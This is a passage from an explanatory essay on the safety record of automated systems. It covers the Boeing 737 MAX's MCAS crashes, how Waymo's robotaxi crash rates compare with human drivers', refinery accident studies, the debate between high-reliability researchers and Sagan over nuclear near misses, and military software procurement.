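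Indonesia's investigators reported in 2019 that nine factors had contributed to the first crash. They included MCAS's reliance on one sensor, a repair shop's miscalibration of that sensor, and manuals that did not explain MCAS to pilots. The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight. That crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely, but did not fully report the problem.

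A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Ethiopian investigators also blamed MCAS in their final report in 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but thought the investigators had said too little about the crew's actions, and it attributed the sensor's failure to a bird strike rather than an electrical defect.

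The MAX fleet had crashed twice in roughly half a million flights when regulators grounded it in March 2019. That is about 4 crashes per million flights, worse than the first generation's rate in the table. A bad design can therefore make a particular model dangerous even when automated aircraft in general have a good record. When the MAX returned to service, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and could no longer activate repeatedly.

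Airbus counts the MAX in generation 3, alongside the 737s of the 1980s, so its two crashes raise the accident rate of the less automated group. Airbus also leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in India in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. These choices matter because fatal accidents are rare. If each generation made about 150 million flights in the decade, the rates correspond to 21 fatal accidents for generation 3 and 6 for generation 4. Moving the two MAX crashes to generation 4 and adding the 787 would change the counts to 19 and 9. Generation 4 would still have about half as many, a smaller advantage than Airbus reports.

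Deaths can rise even when the accident rate falls. *IATA Safety Report 2025* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that the airline industry's rate, which includes non-fatal accidents, fell from 1.42 to 1.32 accidents per million flights between 2024 and 2025, while deaths rose from 244 to 394. Two crashes caused about three-quarters of the 2025 deaths.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Automated airliners still carry two pilots, so their accident record reflects how well people and machines work together. A robotaxi has no human driver on board, although remote staff can send it guidance.

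Waymo publishes the largest comparison of robotaxis with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction varies widely by type of crash:

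| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With one vehicle only | 72 | 2 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |

Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from police crash records and mileage data for the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

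They counted the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash its cars are in, so comparing its rate with human crashes per mile would make the robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The researchers also had no mileage data by time of day, and the cities they studied get little snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies robotaxis at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) that robotaxis are probably safer than people in most conditions, but only where companies are allowed to run them today.

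An independent study also found a large reduction. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published results for about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

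The result varied by city. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. Other robotaxi companies do not publish theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. The finding therefore applies only to Waymo, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to publish its mileage.

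*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among robotaxis and human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company, but it cannot show who crashes more often. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024, then compared those crashes with a national sample of police reports. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

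In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This difference may explain why rear-end crashes fell least in Waymo's figures, since a robotaxi can do less about a driver behind it. Jang found no sign in the data that robotaxis brake abruptly and so get hit more often. If they did, the ratio would make them look better than they are.

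The companies' descriptions are not neutral evidence. The form also records where the vehicles made contact, and in 26 crashes the contact points showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle. The language model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions alone, so Jang used the contact points for the rear-end result.

Empty cars complicate comparisons of injuries, because about half of the driverless crashes involved a robotaxi with no passengers to hurt. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28 per cent of the robotaxi crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. When the robotaxi had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 per cent.

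Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the federal regulator announced an inquiry into whether Waymo had fixed a fault that made its cars pass school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said that every affected car had the corrected software. In one case in Austin, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March 2026.

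### More crashes, but fewer per mile

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. The number rose because the cars drove much further. Over roughly the same period, Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026.

The real improvement is probably smaller than the fall in the rate. IIHS notes that until the regulator changed its rules in 2025, a company had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Some of the fall after the change must come from minor incidents that no longer count.

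The right measure depends on who is using it. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver should compare crashes per mile. A fire department that has to clear the streets needs the total number of incidents, which can grow even as each car improves.

### Whether the miles suffice for deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths, and a rough calculation supports this. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American fatal crash rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.25, human drivers would have about 3.4 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles.

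The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes involving a Waymo before the end of June 2026, in San Francisco and Arizona, and a third in Dallas that August. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time, so two crashes are not enough evidence to conclude that Waymo's fleet is safer.

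If its true rate were half the human rate, Waymo would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles, six times its current total, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The national rate is also an imperfect baseline. It makes human drivers look less safe by including fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal, but safer by counting crashes rather than the vehicles in them.

The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, if the same kinds of crash cause both. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a rare failure that affects many cars at once, because such a failure may not have happened yet.

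### Complexity and accidents in refineries

Airliners and robotaxis show what happened as machines took over work from people, but newer machines differ from older ones in many ways besides complexity, so these cases can't isolate the effect of complexity. Frederick Wolf, of Pacific Lutheran University, tried to measure that effect directly in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). He turned Perrow's idea of complex interactions into an index based on a refinery's process units and the ways they could vary. The more complex refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous substances.

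Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) examined 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's resources and its reliability. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which has the same sample size and period, found a link between resources and accidental releases after controlling for complexity and coupling. Two equally complex plants can therefore have different accident records if one has more money to spend on safety.

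These results support the concern that complex systems fail more often, but they support Perrow's theory less strongly. A refinery with more pipes and valves should have more leaks because more parts can break, even if the leaks never interact. Most releases are also minor, whereas Perrow was trying to explain disasters.

Comparing refineries raises the same measurement question as counting robotaxi crashes. Suppose a complex refinery processes 200,000 barrels a day and has six releases a year, while a simple one processes 50,000 and has two. The complex refinery has three times as many releases, but processing the same amount of oil at four simple ones would result in eight.

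### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's reply

Good management, like resources, might change a complex plant's accident record. From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. These organisations included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear power plant.

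Perrow doubted that any organisation could combine central control with local judgement, but the Berkeley group found that aircraft carrier crews switched between the two. Senior officers made decisions in routine periods. When flying became intense, whoever knew most about the problem took charge, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly and could report their own mistakes without punishment.

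The researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so they could describe what the organisations had in common but could not tell whether others with the same habits had failed.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. He expected them to be a hard case for Perrow's theory because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, and the forces that controlled the weapons had strict discipline, many backups and constant training. But he found a long series of near misses in the archives.

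On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Some safety measures created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack or only a communications failure. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium. A nuclear explosion there would have looked like the Soviet attack that the bomber was supposed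 to help rule out.

Sagan also argued that the military learned too little from these events, because secrecy and fear of blame gave people reasons to play them down. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident, and that the two theories were less opposed than Sagan made them seem.

The remaining disagreement is about how to interpret a near miss. At Volk Field the last safeguard worked, and a reliability researcher can count that as a success. Sagan would ask what would have happened if the officer had been slower. The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion cannot settle this, because by the 3/N rule, about 80 years without one are compatible with a rate as high as one every 27 years.

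### How armed forces buy software

Both theories concentrate on what happens once a system is in use. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that many military software accidents have causes that arise earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which estimated that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions affecting safety were made when designers were first developing the concept.

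American defence contractors have traditionally worked in a fixed sequence from written requirements to design, coding, testing and delivery. Operators try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this sequence causes accidents because it produces confusing controls, leaves developers unaware of how crews will actually use the system, and makes known problems too expensive to fix.

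He examines three accidents. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The second case is the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. According to the Army psychologist John Hawley, one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army fielded it because it had already spent so much money. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker, killing ten sailors, after its crew misunderstood which touchscreen was steering the ship.

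Ding contrasts this with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had developed planning software by releasing frequent updates and working closely with its users, which he argues reduced the safety risks.

Ding's cases show how early decisions can set operators up to fail, but not how often they do. He chose three accidents and one success, and planning an airlift differs from identifying a hostile aircraft in many ways besides how the software was written. A stronger test would compare accidents per hour of use across many military systems, including traditionally developed ones that never had a serious accident.

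His account could explain the mixed record elsewhere. MCAS did what Boeing had specified, but the specification assumed pilots would react faster than one of Boeing's own pilots had managed. Airline pilots did not even know the program existed. Fly-by-wire airliners are more complex than the MAX but have a much better safety record.

### Records without an adversary

Most of the good evidence comes from settings where nobody wants the machine to fail, partly because some accident statistics leave out attacks. Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism and military action from its accident rates. Its table of aircraft generations therefore omits the Ukrainian Boeing 737 that Iranian missiles brought down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, and the Azerbaijani Embraer that Russian air defences hit in December 2024, killing 38. The exclusion makes sense for a study of aircraft design,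 but it means the rates don't measure how automated aircraft fare under attack.

Robotaxis have met only mild opposition. The Los Angeles Times describes Santa Monica residents who obstruct Waymo cars to protest against two new charging stations. When a robotaxi stops for them, they have made it fail, but there is no crash to report.

Armed forces have most of the evidence about how automated systems perform against real adversaries, but far less than airlines have about ordinary flights. Wars are intermittent, commanders keep failures secret, and nobody publishes an error rate per million engagements. The most useful comparison is between the same machine's performance with and without an effective opponent, as with the Excalibur shell before and after Russian forces adapted their jamming.
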